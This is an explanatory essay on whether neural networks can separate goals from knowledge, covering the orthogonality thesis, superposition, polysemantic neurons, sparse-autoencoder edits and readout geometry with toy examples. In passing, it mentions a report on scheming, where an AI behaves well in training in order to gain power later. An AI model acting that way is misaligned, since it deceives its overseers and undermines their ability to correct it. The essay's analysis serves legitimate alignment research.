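# Mixed Neurons and Inseparable Functions: Whether Neural Networks Can Hold Goals Apart from Knowledge

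## The argument from superposition against separate goals

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large store of numbers that training has adjusted, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. The language models behind current chatbots and AI agents are neural networks. People who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as humans intend, describe such systems in terms of knowledge and goals. A system's knowledge is whatever determines what it predicts or answers about the world, whichever outcome it pursues. Its goals are whatever determines which outcomes it acts to bring about, given what it knows. We easily distinguish the two in people. A burglar and a locksmith, for example, may know the same things about locks but have different goals. It is much less obvious whether, and in what sense, knowledge and goals are separate in a neural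 network.

### Knowing without caring

The question matters because many people believe an AI could understand human values perfectly well and still not act on them. This claim is usually made as part of the orthogonality thesis. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* page on Arbital states that agents of any level of intelligence can exist with any kind of goal. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay humanity a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would yield, or searching for a plan that yields more. These are questions of fact, so it should be possible to build an agent that answers them just as well and acts on the answers without being paid. The same agent might predict very accurately what humans will say about right and wrong, and use those predictions much as a chess player uses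 an opponent's habits.

Decision theory has a compact way to write this down. In the notation that Jessica Taylor uses in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), an agent picks the action *a* that makes the following sum as large as possible:

Σ P(w) · U(r(a, w))

The sum is over the ways *w* that the world might be. P(w) is the probability the agent gives to each, r(a, w) is the outcome of the action in that world, and U is the score the agent gives to that outcome. P and r contain the agent's knowledge, and U contains its goal. Replacing only U gives an agent with the same knowledge and a new goal. This agent treats what humans value as another fact about the world.

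Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the point in *Orthogonality*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using the example of aliens who never laugh. The aliens have brains that do not compute humour, but they hold no false beliefs about which jokes are funny. Language models complicate the example because they have to compute a great deal about human concepts. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith notes that such models must grasp what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean early in training. He thinks this makes the concepts more likely to shape a model's motives, but he accepts that a system can know what they mean "without being motivated by them".

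A more radical doubt is whether a language model can have goals separate from its knowledge at all. The orthogonality thesis covers the whole space of possible designs, and Yudkowsky grants on Arbital that particular architectures may not fit it. The formula above describes an agent with a separate utility function U, but nobody wrote one into a language model. It is therefore unclear whether it even makes sense to say that such a model knows what people value and does not care.

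### The goal slot

In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* (2023), Carlsmith named the two parts of the picture behind the claim. The piece belongs to a report on scheming, the possibility that an AI would behave well in training to get power later. He observes that people discussing AI goals tend to divide a system into a "goal slot", which holds whatever the system is after, and a "goal-pursuing engine", which is everything it uses to get there, such as a model of the world and the ability to reason from ends to means. When people debate which goal training will produce, they mostly hold the engine fixed. They imagine that training writes a new goal into the slot and that the engine then shifts smoothly to pursuing it.

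Carlsmith calls a system's goal-directedness clean to the extent that it divides like this. Messy goal-directedness comes from a "tangled kludge" of heuristics, impulses and desires, each triggered by particular circumstances, which makes it hard to separate the system's goals from its beliefs and skills. He says he isn't fully clear on the distinction between clean and messy, and treats it as a spectrum with humans somewhere in the middle. A person can reason out how to do an unfamiliar task, which looks like an engine accepting a new goal, but the same person may reach into a cookie jar without deciding to. It is also doubtful that more capable systems must be cleaner. Explicit reasoning suits varied environments, but rules of thumb work better when a system must act quickly in a narrow range of them. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade,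 though those instincts would be wrong for cryptocurrency.

Carlsmith illustrates how messiness affects a goal with a story about two applicants for a job on a factory farm, equal in intelligence and stamina. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred is indifferent to animals and to the money, but loves doing the farm's tasks efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better. Bob handles the animals too gently and is distracted by horror, because his compassion is tied up with his abilities as well as his values. If an AI resembles Bob, a small adjustment in training cannot swap its goal and leave its abilities intact; training would also have to change its habits of attention, its tastes and its heuristics. Carlsmith does not conclude that messy systems are safe, since humans are messy and still seek power.

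### How a network holds information

Carlsmith leaves open how cleanly the mechanisms of a real network separate goals from knowledge.

A neural network is made of layers, and each layer is made of neurons. For a given input, each neuron outputs a single number. The list of a layer's outputs is its activation vector, which changes with every input. The weights are stored parameters that determine how each layer's outputs depend on those of the previous layer. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the network runs.

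A feature is a property whose value the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that some features have their own neurons, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *What are polysemantic neurons* describes one that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers have tested whether such neurons track something that cats and cars share. A neuron that tracked sleekness, for example, should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but in tests of this sort only cats and cars activated the neurons.

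Features often correspond instead to directions in the space of possible activation vectors. For example, networks represent words as lists of numbers, and the difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". That shared difference is a direction for gender. Directions need not be perpendicular. If they overlap slightly, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions and their values can still be recovered, which researchers call superposition.

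A layer of two neurons can illustrate how goal-related features share neurons with other features. Suppose it represents three features: the text is in French, the text is about medicine, and the request should be refused. The first two are facts about the input, while the third bears on what the system will do. French adds (1, 0) to the activation vector, medicine adds (−0.5, 0.87), and refusal adds (−0.5, −0.87), so the three feature vectors are 120 degrees apart. Medicine and refusal each change the activations of both neurons, so neither neuron holds goal-related content alone. A later layer can still recover the features. For each one, it multiplies the activation vector by the feature's vector, entry by entry, adds the products, and sets a negative total to zero. For a harmless, non-medical text in French, the readings for French, medicine and refusal are 1, 0 and 0. For a harmless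 French text about medicine, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identify the right features but at half their strength. This error, called interference, does little harm if the network's features are seldom active together.

Training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but it stored more than two when they were rarely active.

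### The argument in four steps

Facts like these seem to give the doubt about goals a footing in the machinery. Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Neural networks mix goal-related and factual content in the same units.
2. So no part of a network holds only goals, and no part holds only knowledge.
3. A system can know human values without caring about them only if it has such parts.
4. So the distinction between knowing and caring does not apply to neural networks.

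There is good evidence that units are mixed in general. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's output for only 5,203 of them (under 2 per cent). But this figure only measures how many neurons resist a simple label, so it doesn't show how often goals and facts share a neuron. The premise that knowing without caring requires separate parts comes from the idea of a goal slot. If "does not care" means that the slot contains something other than human values, then a system with no slot can neither care nor fail to care.

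If a network has no goals apart from its knowledge, the question of whether it also cares about the human values it understands no longer arises. The conclusion therefore gives no assurance that the network will act on those values, and it removes any comfort from the thought that a well-behaved model cares about them. Inferring that understanding brings caring from the claim that the two are mixed requires a further premise about what the mixture contains.

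The argument is a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have published it in this form, and the closest published arguments do not start from neurons.

### The nearest published arguments

The cybernetician Francis Heylighen comes closest to this argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He writes that large language models "do not separate knowledge from values", so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. A model learns to continue human writing, and people mostly write what their readers find acceptable. It will therefore complete "Killing innocent people is" with "morally wrong" and almost never with "OK". In his view, the same probability estimate selects for both truth and decency. Heylighen adds that no intelligence could work otherwise. A chess game with 30 options at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰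 possible 500-word answers. No physical machine can score them all against a goal, so something must first select which options to consider, and in his account values do this.

Both halves of Heylighen's argument have gaps. Human writing includes crime novels and court records, and a model that predicts them well has learned how villains reason. The need for a filter shows that a system must favour some options early, but the filter need not consist of humane values. A chess program's filter, for example, consists of chess knowledge. Heylighen also holds that a language model's goals come from its user's prompt, and he worries about users with bad goals. But a model with many users uses the same knowledge for many goals, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it does not separate knowledge from goals.

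Beren Millidge, in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), argues that keeping goals separate from knowledge takes enormous computation. Some planning programs do have a separate world model, planner and reward function, any of which a programmer can replace, but they have to work out consequences at every step. Many learning systems instead acquire an amortised policy, a rule that maps situations straight to actions. A policy learned for one reward may be useless for another, and the system may never learn facts that were not needed for its own reward. Millidge accepts that one could design an agent for any goal, and doubts only that a finished agent can switch freely between goals while it runs. He puts full separation at one end of a trade-off, with humans and current networks at various points along it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope quote him in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for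 AI doom* (2024) to support their own case against goal slots.

Taylor goes further and doubts that agents in general divide into a part that holds values and a part that holds beliefs. One of her arguments uses the formula given earlier. Suppose we double an agent's probability for every rainy world, rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, and halve the score of every outcome in those worlds. Each product of probability and score keeps its old proportion to the others, so the agent chooses the same actions as before, and we cannot tell from its choices alone which part comes from belief and which from value. Taylor rates this argument below another of hers. The argument is limited because the two versions of the agent would give different answers if asked how likely rain is, provided they answered honestly. She also argues that what looks like a store of values in the human brain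 may be closer to a learned estimate of how good each action is, which includes plenty of factual learning, and that people revise the values they act on through language and reflection. She adds that none of this implies that a superintelligence would be morally good.

Others have made similar claims about minds in general. Conjecture's *Human decision processes are not well factored* treats people's reluctance to update as a sign that values and beliefs are entangled, so that changing one can change the other. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes that an agent's representation of its situation is a way of distinguishing what matters to its goals from what does not, so its goals and representations depend on each other.

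### Four kinds of mixing

These papers all claim that goals and knowledge are mixed, but none uses "mixed" to mean that a neuron responds to two things. The word covers at least four conditions, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

The numbered argument starts from mixing in units, where a single neuron's output varies with both goal-related and factual features. Mixing in directions means that the directions representing two features overlap, so reading or altering one feature disturbs the other. A network can have mixing in units without much mixing in directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports work by Gurnee and colleagues in which a concept could be recovered cleanly from small combinations of polysemantic neurons.

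Mixing in weights concerns what the network stores rather than what it computes on a given input. The same parameters may help produce both a factual answer and a choice between outcomes. If so, retraining the network on one could change the other, even if the network represents them along clearly separate directions when it runs.

Goals and knowledge are mixed in function to the extent that they cannot vary independently, wherever in the network they are represented. The mixing is complete when no available intervention can change the goal without also changing the knowledge or making it unusable for the new goal. Millidge's single-reward agent comes close to this because another goal cannot use what the agent never learned, which would be true even if each of its neurons responded to exactly one feature. In the two-neuron layer, the functions are separable even though both neurons carry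 both the refusal and medical features, because a later layer could stop acting on its refusal reading and still recognise medical texts as well as before.

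## Neurons that respond to both goals and facts

The argument against separate goals starts from polysemantic neurons, so it depends on what those neurons are evidence of. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation of such neurons, within machine learning, to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons. Neuroscientists usually call the phenomenon mixed selectivity.

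Whether a neuron responds to unrelated features is partly a matter of judgement. A neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks might mix two topics, or it might just track the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies such shared word forms as a confound in measures of polysemanticity. A neuron could also track a concept that the observer doesn't know. A neuron that tracked entropy would respond to both hot gases and gases that had just mixed, but someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see no connection between them.

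Many neurons seem mixed on any reading, though. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia family of language models for neurons that respond to two-word phrases such as "social security" but not to either word in other contexts. For each of the 21 phrases they tested, they found neurons that distinguished the phrase almost perfectly from its near misses. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons were active for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Combining neurons could still identify a phrase, however. Three neurons that responded to "social security" also responded to many other things, but these mostly differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three outputs separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed.

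### A goal and a fact in two neurons

The same thing can happen with a goal and a fact. Suppose a network controls a delivery robot, and one layer has two neurons that represent two features. The first feature, *g*, is how strongly the robot favours speed over caution. The second, *k*, is whether the floor ahead is wet. The goal lies along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and the fact along (−1, 1)/√2, so the outputs are:

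neuron 1 = (g − k)/√2

neuron 2 = (g + k)/√2

Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular, so a later layer can recover each feature exactly. It gets *g* by adding the two outputs and dividing by √2, and *k* by subtracting the first output from the second and dividing by √2.

Now suppose the robot favours speed and the floor is dry, so that g = 1 and k = 0. Both neurons have an output of about 0.71. An engineer who wants to remove the preference for speed might set neuron 1 to zero, which leaves (0, 0.71). The goal and fact readings are then both 0.5, so half of the preference remains and the robot will react to a wet patch that isn't there. With neuron 1 at zero, both readings equal (g + k)/2 for any input, so later layers cannot separate the goal from the fact. If the floor is wet instead, neuron 1 is already at zero and the edit does nothing.

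The engineer could instead use directional ablation, which subtracts the part of the activation vector **a** that lies along a chosen direction **d** of length one:

**a** − (**a** · **d**)**d**

If **d** is the goal direction, the goal reading falls to 0 on every input and the fact reading doesn't change. On a wet floor, for example, the activation vector changes from (0, 1.41) to (−0.71, 0.71), which gives a goal reading of 0 and a fact reading of 1.

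The mixing in this layer comes entirely from the choice of axes, and it disappears if we use one axis along each feature instead of one per neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar 45-degree rotation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to explain why they define superposition by the overlap between directions. A rotation can make every neuron polysemantic, but it leaves the angles between features unchanged and loses no information.

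This is a counterexample to the second step of the argument, that if a network's units are mixed, no part of it holds only goals. Both of the robot's neurons are mixed, but one direction carries only the goal. A direction counts as a part of the network because each neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of this layer's outputs, which measures their activity along some direction.

Neurons are not entirely arbitrary axes, however, because many layers apply a function to each neuron separately, such as one that sets negative outputs to zero. Gurnee and colleagues note that this makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful. They found some that looked dedicated to one feature, including a neuron for French. Setting it to zero made the smallest Pythia model 8 per cent worse at predicting French text and left other text nearly unaffected, so an edit to a single neuron can sometimes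 be precise. In the largest model they studied, the corresponding figure for French was only 0.2 per cent. But language models also have a residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. No such function acts on each of its axes separately, so there is no reason to expect its features to line up with them.

### Mixed neurons without a shortage of room

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. The robot's layer had enough neurons for each feature to have its own, but training could still produce mixed neurons like these in several ways.

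One is that training has little reason to line features up with neurons. If two features are rarely active together, they seldom disturb each other, and the gain from giving each its own neuron may be too small to matter. Mixed neurons can also be the natural way to do a calculation. A layer whose neurons can only add up their inputs and cut off negative totals has no direct way to multiply *x* by *y*, but it can use the identity

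xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

and approximate each square with straight-line pieces. The neurons then respond to x + y or to x − y. A researcher who varied one input at a time would find that every neuron responds to both, although there are only two quantities to represent. One could also say that x + y and x − y are the real features here, and that the researcher was looking for the wrong ones.

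Features also need not be directions. For example, a network might encode information in the length of an activation vector as well as its direction, and a search for directions would then miss part of what the vector represents. The success of simple linear readouts suggests that networks represent a lot of information along directions, but doesn't rule out exceptions.

At the extreme, a network might have nothing worth calling features. Theorists who study how much a network of a given size can store have designed networks that work like lookup tables, assigning each input a number and extracting that number's binary digits. A neuron that carried the third digit would be active for about half of the inputs, which might have nothing else in common. If a network stored a goal this way, directional ablation would be of little use. However, these designs often need extremely large or small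 weights, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce them.

Neurons can also become mixed by chance, which Lecomte et al. call incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* A network starts training with random weights, and one neuron may happen to respond slightly more than the others to two unrelated features. Training can then strengthen both links, particularly if it rewards the network for keeping few neurons active. With *n* features and *m* neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting out with the same best neuron. There are about n²/2 pairs, so we should expect about n²/(2m) such collisions. Roughly half of them last, leaving about n²/(4m) mixed neurons. In these cases, one feature pushes the neuron's output up and the other pushes it down, so a later layer can use the output's sign to distinguish them. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 mixed neurons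 in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. In toy networks of these sizes, the counts came close to the prediction.

Two features that share a neuron in this way point in opposite directions along the same line. They therefore overlap, even though the layer has spare dimensions, and directional ablation would delete both. An edit that removed only the positive outputs would delete one and keep the other.

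A goal and a fact probably would not often share a neuron in this way. The toy networks never had two features active at once, so features could share a neuron without interfering with each other. A system's goal is presumably active on most inputs, so any fact that shared its neuron would keep cancelling it out, and training would tend to separate the two.

### Composition and superposition

People often say that networks have "distributed representations", meaning that they spread information over many neurons. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that the phrase covers two different strategies, composition and superposition. He sets aside rotated layers like the robot's as a trivial third case, since rotation doesn't change the geometry.

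Olah borrows his examples from a 1989 paper by Thorpe about how neurons might represent coloured shapes. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off. The simplest code has 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code needs only eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and a green square turns on two of them. The square's representation is distributed, but each neuron has one clear meaning. A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns. Each neuron then helps represent many unrelated coloured shapes, which Olah describes as maximal superposition. However, with this code, a later layer cannot pick out most colours or shapes with a weighted sum.

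The two strategies trade off because they draw on the same limited set of patterns. A layer of *m* on-off neurons has 2^m patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, the layer needs 2^n patterns, so *n* cannot be larger than *m*. If only one feature is ever active at a time, each feature needs only one pattern, so the layer can represent up to about 2^m features. Real networks can combine the strategies because most features are inactive most of the time.

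Researchers can easily mistake a combination of unmixed neurons for superposition, because detecting a feature takes several neurons in both cases. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons for whether a person is alive, for the person's gender and for particular sports. A model could represent "living female soccer player" by combining three such neurons, none of them mixed.

Composition may make goals harder to separate from knowledge than mixed neurons do. A system whose goal is to keep patients alive might build that goal from the same features for "patient" and "alive" that it uses to answer factual questions. Deleting the "patient" feature would then damage both the goal and the knowledge, even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. To change only the goal, an engineer would have to alter how the system uses the feature when it chooses actions.

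### Editing neurons and editing learned features

In the robot's layer we knew the directions in advance. Researchers who study a trained network have to find them, and for this they often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum:

**x** = f₁**v**₁ + f₂**v**₂ + … + **b** + **ε**

The **v**s are directions, each *f* is how much of one direction is present, **b** is a constant vector and **ε** is the error, meaning the part that the sum doesn't capture. Training favours a small error and few active directions, so most *f*s are zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each learned direction matches a feature that the network uses.

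In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared edits to learned features with edits to neurons. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could score perfectly by tracking gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It identified the profession correctly 61.9 per cent of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4 per cent of the time.

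The researchers estimated how much each learned feature affected the classifier's answers and found 67 that mattered. They read text samples that activated each one and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession, including some that promote feminine words in biographies of women. They then set those 55 to zero. This procedure, which they named SHIFT, needs no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, because a person decides what the classifier should ignore.

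They tried to do the same with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They then gave the neuron method an advantage by using the labels of the balanced data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to tracking gender, and fixed each at its average output. For comparison, they also used the labels to choose 55 learned features. The table gives the accuracies in per cent. A gender score of 50 means that the classifier ignores gender, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

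| Edit | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons, chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 learned features, chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 learned features, chosen by people (SHIFT) | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT followed by retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| None, but trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

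Editing learned features worked much better than editing neurons. The neuron edit raised the classifier's accuracy on professions but left much of its reliance on gender in place. This may be partly because Marks and colleagues limited each edit to 55 units. In a separate grammar test, they needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's performance, while fewer than 100 learned features accounted for most of it. We don't know how editing several hundred neurons would have changed the classifier.

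The task was also very easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that 10 of the 55 features sit right after the model's first step, where it has only looked up each word. Zeroing those 10 alone brought accuracy on professions to 85.6 per cent. A new classifier, trained on the same biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted, reached 93.7 per cent without any edit to the network. The post does not treat SHIFT as a bad method, but it points out that separating a profession from the word "she" is very different from separating what people want from what looks good to them.

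A later paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025), tested whether a language model could lose its demographic stereotypes and still recognise demographic groups. Removing selected learned features from Google's Gemma-2-9B reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, while the model remained as accurate at recognising the demographics associated with names. A different method of choosing features worked better for stereotypes about education. A stereotype is not a goal, but this experiment comes closer to separating knowing something from acting on it, because the model kept its knowledge of demographics while using it less to stereotype.

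### How far to trust learned features

These results depend on sparse autoencoders, and more recent work has raised doubts about them. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, turned SHIFT into an automatic score. A program replaces the human judge and removes the features that contribute most to detecting the unwanted cue. The score is

(A_edited − A_before)/(A_ideal − A_before)

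where each *A* is the classifier's accuracy on the intended task, and "ideal" refers to a classifier that never learned the cue. By this formula, the feature edit in the table would score 0.86 and the neuron edit 0.44.

The automatic version proved unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested it on artificial activations built from known features. He included a perfect autoencoder, whose directions were the true features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the program removed 500 features at a time, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. Chanin recommends against using the score at all. High scores on this benchmark therefore add little support, but his finding doesn't overturn the original experiment, in which people chose the features and the evidence was the classifier's accuracy.

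It is even more doubtful that the learned directions are the network's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, although they reproduced the activations fairly well. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) adds a theoretical reason for caution, since features that are often active together tend to be mixed in the learned features. If a goal is active whenever certain facts are, an autoencoder might merge them even if the network represents them separately.

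Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting points, and tested them on real language models. One test was to make a model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The near-random directions scored 0.73 on tests like this, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. The researchers present this as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Still, a successful edit is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

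This matters less for separability than it might seem, because the evidence is which behaviour changed and which stayed the same. If an edit changes the country but not the language, the two are separable in that model, whatever we think of the directions the researchers used.

A neuron that responds to both a goal and a fact is therefore a good reason not to edit a network one neuron at a time, but it isn't evidence that the two are inseparable. Whether they can be separated depends on the angle between the directions that represent them and on how later layers use those directions. We can't learn either from a single neuron.

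## Reading and changing features whose directions overlap

The delivery robot was an easy case because its goal and its fact lay along perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some directions must overlap, and editing a goal could disturb how the network reads a fact. The size of the disturbance depends on the angle between the two directions and on the readouts that later layers use.

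### A definition in two parts

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) define superposition by two conditions, which a set of features must meet together:

1. Each feature's direction overlaps with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, meaning that their dot product isn't zero.
2. A single decoder recovers every feature in the set to a stated tolerance.

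A decoder is any procedure that turns an activation vector into estimates of the features' values. Its score on each feature is

R² = 1 − (average squared error)/(variance of the feature)

An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and an R² of 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average value. For a tolerance of 0.05, every feature needs an R² of at least 0.95.

The first condition excludes the robot's layer, however mixed its neurons look, and the second excludes layers where overlap has destroyed the values. This matters for the argument against separate goals, because saying that a goal and a fact are in superposition implies that some decoder can recover both. However, the score is an average over the inputs the network normally receives, so a decoder can pass and still fail on rare inputs or on activation vectors that an engineer has edited.

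### What a linear readout picks up

The simplest decoder is linear. Suppose the activation vector is a sum of feature directions **w**, each multiplied by its feature's value *f*, plus a leftover **ε** that the features don't account for:

**a** = f₁**w**₁ + f₂**w**₂ + … + **ε**

To read feature *i*, a later layer takes the dot product of **a** with a readout vector **r**ᵢ. Multiplying out the sum gives

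**r**ᵢ · **a** = (**r**ᵢ · **w**ᵢ)fᵢ + Σ(**r**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)fⱼ + **r**ᵢ · **ε**

where the sum runs over all the other features *j*. Shi and colleagues call the three terms signal, cross-talk and residual. If every direction has length one and the readout vector is simply the feature's own direction, the signal is exactly fᵢ, and the cross-talk from each other feature is its value times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. We can call this the naive readout.

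A result called the Welch bound limits how small the cosines can be. For *n* directions of length one in *m* dimensions, with *n* larger than *m*, the largest cosine (ignoring its sign) is at least

√((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

The proof uses the table of dot products between all pairs of directions, including each direction with itself. The squares of its entries add up to at least n²/m. The entries that compare a direction with itself contribute n, so the other n(n − 1) entries contribute at least n(n − m)/m. The largest of these other squares is at least their average, and the square root of that average gives the bound.

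For three directions in two dimensions, the bound is 0.5, which directions 120 degrees apart achieve. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, a plausible width for a language model's layer, the bound is about 0.016. A wide layer can therefore hold many more features than it has dimensions without any two having to overlap much.

### Changing a goal without changing a fact

Suppose the robot's two directions now have a cosine of 0.1, so that they are about 84 degrees apart. As before, *g* is the robot's preference for speed and *k* is whether the floor is wet. The naive reading of the floor is

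k + 0.1g

If an engineer moves the goal from +1 (speed) to −1 (caution), the reading falls by 0.2, from 1.1 to 0.9 on a wet floor and from 0.1 to −0.1 on a dry one. A later layer that treats anything above 0.5 as wet will still classify both floors correctly. With a cosine of 0.6, the same edit would move the wet-floor reading from 1.6 to 0.4, and the robot would treat the wet floor as dry.

A better readout removes the shift entirely. If the later layer uses

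**r** = (**w**ₖ − 0.1**w**_g)/0.99

then **r** · **w**ₖ is 1 and **r** · **w**_g is 0, so the reading is exactly *k* whatever the goal is. The directions still overlap as much as they did before. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy" whose directions overlap but which linear readouts recover perfectly. Each readout needs to be perpendicular to the other feature's direction, whereas the two feature directions don't need to be perpendicular to each other. Garg and colleagues even construct a layer in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and linear readouts still work.

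Correcting for overlap makes the readout more sensitive to noise. The corrected readout has length 1/√(1 − c²), where *c* is the cosine between the two features' directions, and it multiplies random noise by the same factor. A cosine of 0.1 increases the noise by half a per cent, while a cosine of 0.9 more than doubles it. Nearly parallel features are therefore hard to read precisely, though a noiseless layer could still keep them independent.

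When a layer has more features than dimensions, no set of linear readouts can cancel all of the cross-talk. But keeping facts apart from one goal is much easier. Every fact's readout can be perpendicular to the goal's direction if the readouts use only 4,095 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions.

The engineer can choose which direction to add, but not the readouts, which training has fixed in the weights of later layers. If those layers use corrected readouts, adding −2**w**_g reverses the goal and leaves the fact alone. If they use naive ones, the engineer should instead move along (**w**_g − 0.1**w**ₖ)/0.99, which is perpendicular to the fact's direction. On a network with corrected readouts, this second edit would shift the fact by about +0.2, which is the kind of error it was meant to prevent. Finding the right edit therefore requires measuring the angle between the features and also knowing,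 or finding out by trial, how the rest of the network reads them.

### Many features at once

In a real layer, many features are active besides one goal and one fact. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Reversing a goal would then move a typical naive reading of a fact by about 0.03. If 100 other features are active with a value of one, each adds an error of about 0.016 with a random sign. These errors partly cancel, so their total is typically about √100 × 0.016, or 0.16. Reversing the goal therefore disturbs the reading of the fact about a fifth as much as the other active features do.

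This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the shift from the goal is the same on every input and so doesn't average out as random errors do. Errors can also be much larger for some features than for a typical one. With a million features and 100 of them active, we should expect at least one inactive feature to have a reading of around 0.75 by chance.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives a bound on these unlucky cases for random directions. With *n* features, of which *k* are active with values between −1 and 1, and no other noise, every naive reading is within *e* of the truth with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of dimensions is at least

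(2k/e²) ln(2n/δ)

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the formula guarantees a 99 per cent probability that every reading is within 0.5 of the true value, as long as no more than 26 features are active. The formula is conservative, but it shows roughly how many active features a simple readout can handle.

The width here grows in proportion to the number of active features. Garg and colleagues proved that it must grow almost as fast as the square of that number if one linear decoder has to work for every possible combination. The two results are compatible because the stricter requirement includes combinations in which all the errors have the same sign. One hundred errors of 0.016 with the same sign add up to 1.6, which is more than the signal.

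Nonlinear decoders can do better. Methods that search for the smallest set of features that explains an activation vector can recover every combination when the vector's width is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Vompa points out that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can do this kind of decoding over several steps. A language model might therefore use features that overlap too much for a linear probe, which is a simple readout that researchers train on the activations. So a network may be able to distinguish a goal from a fact even when a linear probe can't.

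### Features that are active together

Sometimes a better decoder can't help. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, a layer with one dimension and two features. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the activation is the first minus the second:

a = f₁ − f₂

Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other. Both contribute equally to the variation in *a*, so the best linear readout of either explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout, which sets negative totals to zero, reads the first feature from *a* and the second from −*a*. It makes a mistake only when both features are active, because they cancel and the activation is zero, just as if neither were there. Its score is

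R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

The ReLU readout explains 99 per cent of the variance when each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, but none when each is active on half of them.

The same thing can happen in the two-neuron layer with features for French, medicine and refusal. Its three directions add up to zero, so a request that is in French, is about medicine and should be refused produces the activation vector (0, 0). A request with none of these features produces the same vector, so no decoder of any kind can tell the two requests apart from this layer's activations.

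If an engineer subtracts the refusal direction from the first request's activation vector, the vector becomes (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for French and medicine both rise from 0 to 0.5. On this input, the goal-related feature determines whether later layers can recover the facts. The features are not independent here because they are active together in a space too small for them.

### Whether goals are rare enough

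Superposition works best when features are rarely active, but a goal is probably active on most inputs. If a goal active on 90 per cent of inputs shared the one-dimensional layer with a fact active on 1 per cent, the ReLU readout would explain only about 9 per cent of the fact's variance.

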